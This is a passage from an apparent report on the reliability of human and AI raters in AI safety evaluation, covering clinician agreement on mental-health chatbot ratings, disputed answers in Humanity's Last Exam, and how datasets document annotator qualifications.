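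The six clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study agreed with each other far more than the psychiatrists did. Two were psychologists and four were counsellors or family therapists, all licensed. Three of them rated each of 90 simulated conversations, and all three chose the same rating in about 75% of cases. Their agreement was 0.77 on a version of a measure on which the psychiatrists scored 0.15.

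Part of the reason may be the rating form, which had 30 specific items. For one item, the clinicians judged whether the chatbot asked a user who might be at risk at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts. An equally specific rule about reminders could have prevented the disagreement between psychiatrists A and C. The clinicians also received feedback after every 30 conversations, and all six worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, so they may have shared habits that other clinicians don't have.

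A detailed form produces agreement among raters because its designers have already made the difficult decisions. Those decisions may still be wrong, but outsiders can see what they were. A detailed form also seems to help AI judges. An AI using the same form agreed with the clinicians' majority view at 0.81. This doesn't mean the AI was a better rater than the clinicians, because the majority view of three people is steadier than any one person's view and therefore easier to match.

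The psychologists seldom disagreed with both of their colleagues. The three raters split two to one 113 times, and the psychologist was the odd one out in only seven of those cases. If each rater had been equally likely to dissent, the psychologist would have done so about 38 times. This could reflect better judgement, a closer knowledge of the form, or colleagues who thought alike for some other reason.

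Checking qualifications is most useful for questions with a correct answer, such as whether a dose is safe for a four-year-old. It doesn't settle how much risk a developer should accept from a chatbot, or whether a blunt warning is worth the chance that a frightened user will close the page. Experts can advise on such questions, but the developer has to choose a policy and write it down before anyone can measure how often the chatbot breaks it.

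Some factual questions are too hard even for verified clinicians. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found clinical judgement predicted suicide only slightly better than chance. In trials of the current American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, agreement between clinicians ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. Those clinicians were assessing real patients, whereas a safety rater sees a few lines of text.

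### Errors in an expert-written exam

Humanity's Last Exam shows that errors can survive in a benchmark written by specialists. Its organisers came from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI. In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, estimated that published research directly contradicts the answers to 29% of the benchmark's chemistry and biology questions without pictures, with a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of 149 questions that it had vetted.

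Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) responded in a revised version of their paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*. They report a follow-up in which experts disagreed with 15.4% of the exam's answers overall and 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health.

Much of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from how the two groups counted. When Phan and colleagues treated an answer as disputed if even one expert disagreed with it, the rate for biology, chemistry and health rose to 25%, close to the bottom of FutureHouse's range. Both groups had an interest in the result, since FutureHouse had tested its own agents on these questions and the creators had a benchmark to defend. Even by the lowest of these figures, experts dispute about one answer in seven. The creators also started HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam they can keep correcting.

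Zhai and colleagues later repaired 1,143 of the exam's questions and measured how the errors had affected AI models' scores. Some repairs changed only the explanation or the formatting, so not all 1,143 had wrong answers. On the questions where the problem or the answer changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. Its accuracy on all the exam's questions without pictures rose from 33% to 43%.

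The same three models did best on the corrected exam. Gemini 3 Pro still led, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but its lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 to 4.9 percentage points. The corrections may favor AI models somewhat because the researchers consulted AI-generated solutions while repairing the questions, although human experts made the final decisions.

Humanity's Last Exam measures knowledge, not safety, but similar errors in a safety test's answer key could make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a developer uses biology questions to judge whether a model knows enough to help someone make a weapon, and plans to add safeguards if the model scores at least 75%. If 29% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 71%, and the developer won't add the safeguards.

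### What researchers publish about their raters

Anyone who uses a safety dataset needs to know who labelled it and how the builders confirmed their skills. Published accounts differ a great deal:

| Study or dataset | Raters | Published evidence of their qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues, Bangla hate speech | 3 graduate students | The researchers call them domain experts |
| PolyGuard, harmful text in 17 languages | 191 Prolific workers | Languages listed in their profiles and past approval rates |
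| Aquilina and colleagues, distress posts | 321 Prolific workers | Identities that they reported themselves |
| Jafari and colleagues, mental health answers | 3 psychiatrists | Certification, specialty, experience and approach to treatment |
| Bentley and colleagues, suicide risk | 6 clinicians | Types of licence and 8 to 21 years of clinical experience |

"Domain expert" is the least informative description, since the domain could be hate speech, Bangla or computer science. A large headcount can be almost as vague. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) credits work with more than 170 mental health experts for a 65% to 80% reduction in answers that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted. The headcount doesn't show how many of the experts judged answers about psychosis, or how often they agreed.

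Some widely used datasets contain nothing about individual raters. Each record in Anthropic's public preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness consists of two conversations, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Users can't tell which choices came from the same person, so they can't estimate each rater's reliability. Anthropic's separate red-teaming data gives each contractor an anonymous number, so users can at least spot someone whose work is consistently odd.

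Agreement figures are often missing too. Jafari and colleagues cite a review which found that most major papers on training AI with human feedback left them out. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) describe similar problems over twenty years of research that uses people to judge computer-generated text. Researchers often gave raters vague instructions or never defined what they were rating, and practitioners were unsure what expertise raters needed. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that these problems also undermine AI judges, because developers usually test them against human ratings.

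Researchers have proposed standard forms for this information. Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018, are short descriptions that accompany a language dataset. They give the variety of language, such as Mexican Spanish, and details about the annotators, including their age, native language and relevant training. CrowdWorkSheets, a 2022 proposal from a team led by Mark Díaz at Google, covers the whole process of collecting labels. Dataset builders who follow it explain which perspectives the task needs, how they chose annotators, which platform they used, what they paid, and how they dealt with disagreement.

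If a contractor has lied about being a nurse, a data statement that lists her as one makes the claim more believable. The dataset's builders should therefore say how they checked each qualification, for example by finding the nurse on an official register, or say that they relied on her profile. They should also say how many labels each group of raters supplied, because general contractors may have labelled nearly all the questions about children in a dataset that lists ten paediatricians.

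Detailed descriptions of raters can identify them, especially when there are only three. Bentley and colleagues partly avoid this by giving ranges, such as 8 to 21 years of experience, instead of a profile of each clinician. A dataset builder could also publish its raters' catch rate and false-alarm rate on a sample labelled by verified experts. Those two numbers don't identify anyone, and other researchers could use them to correct the harm rate.
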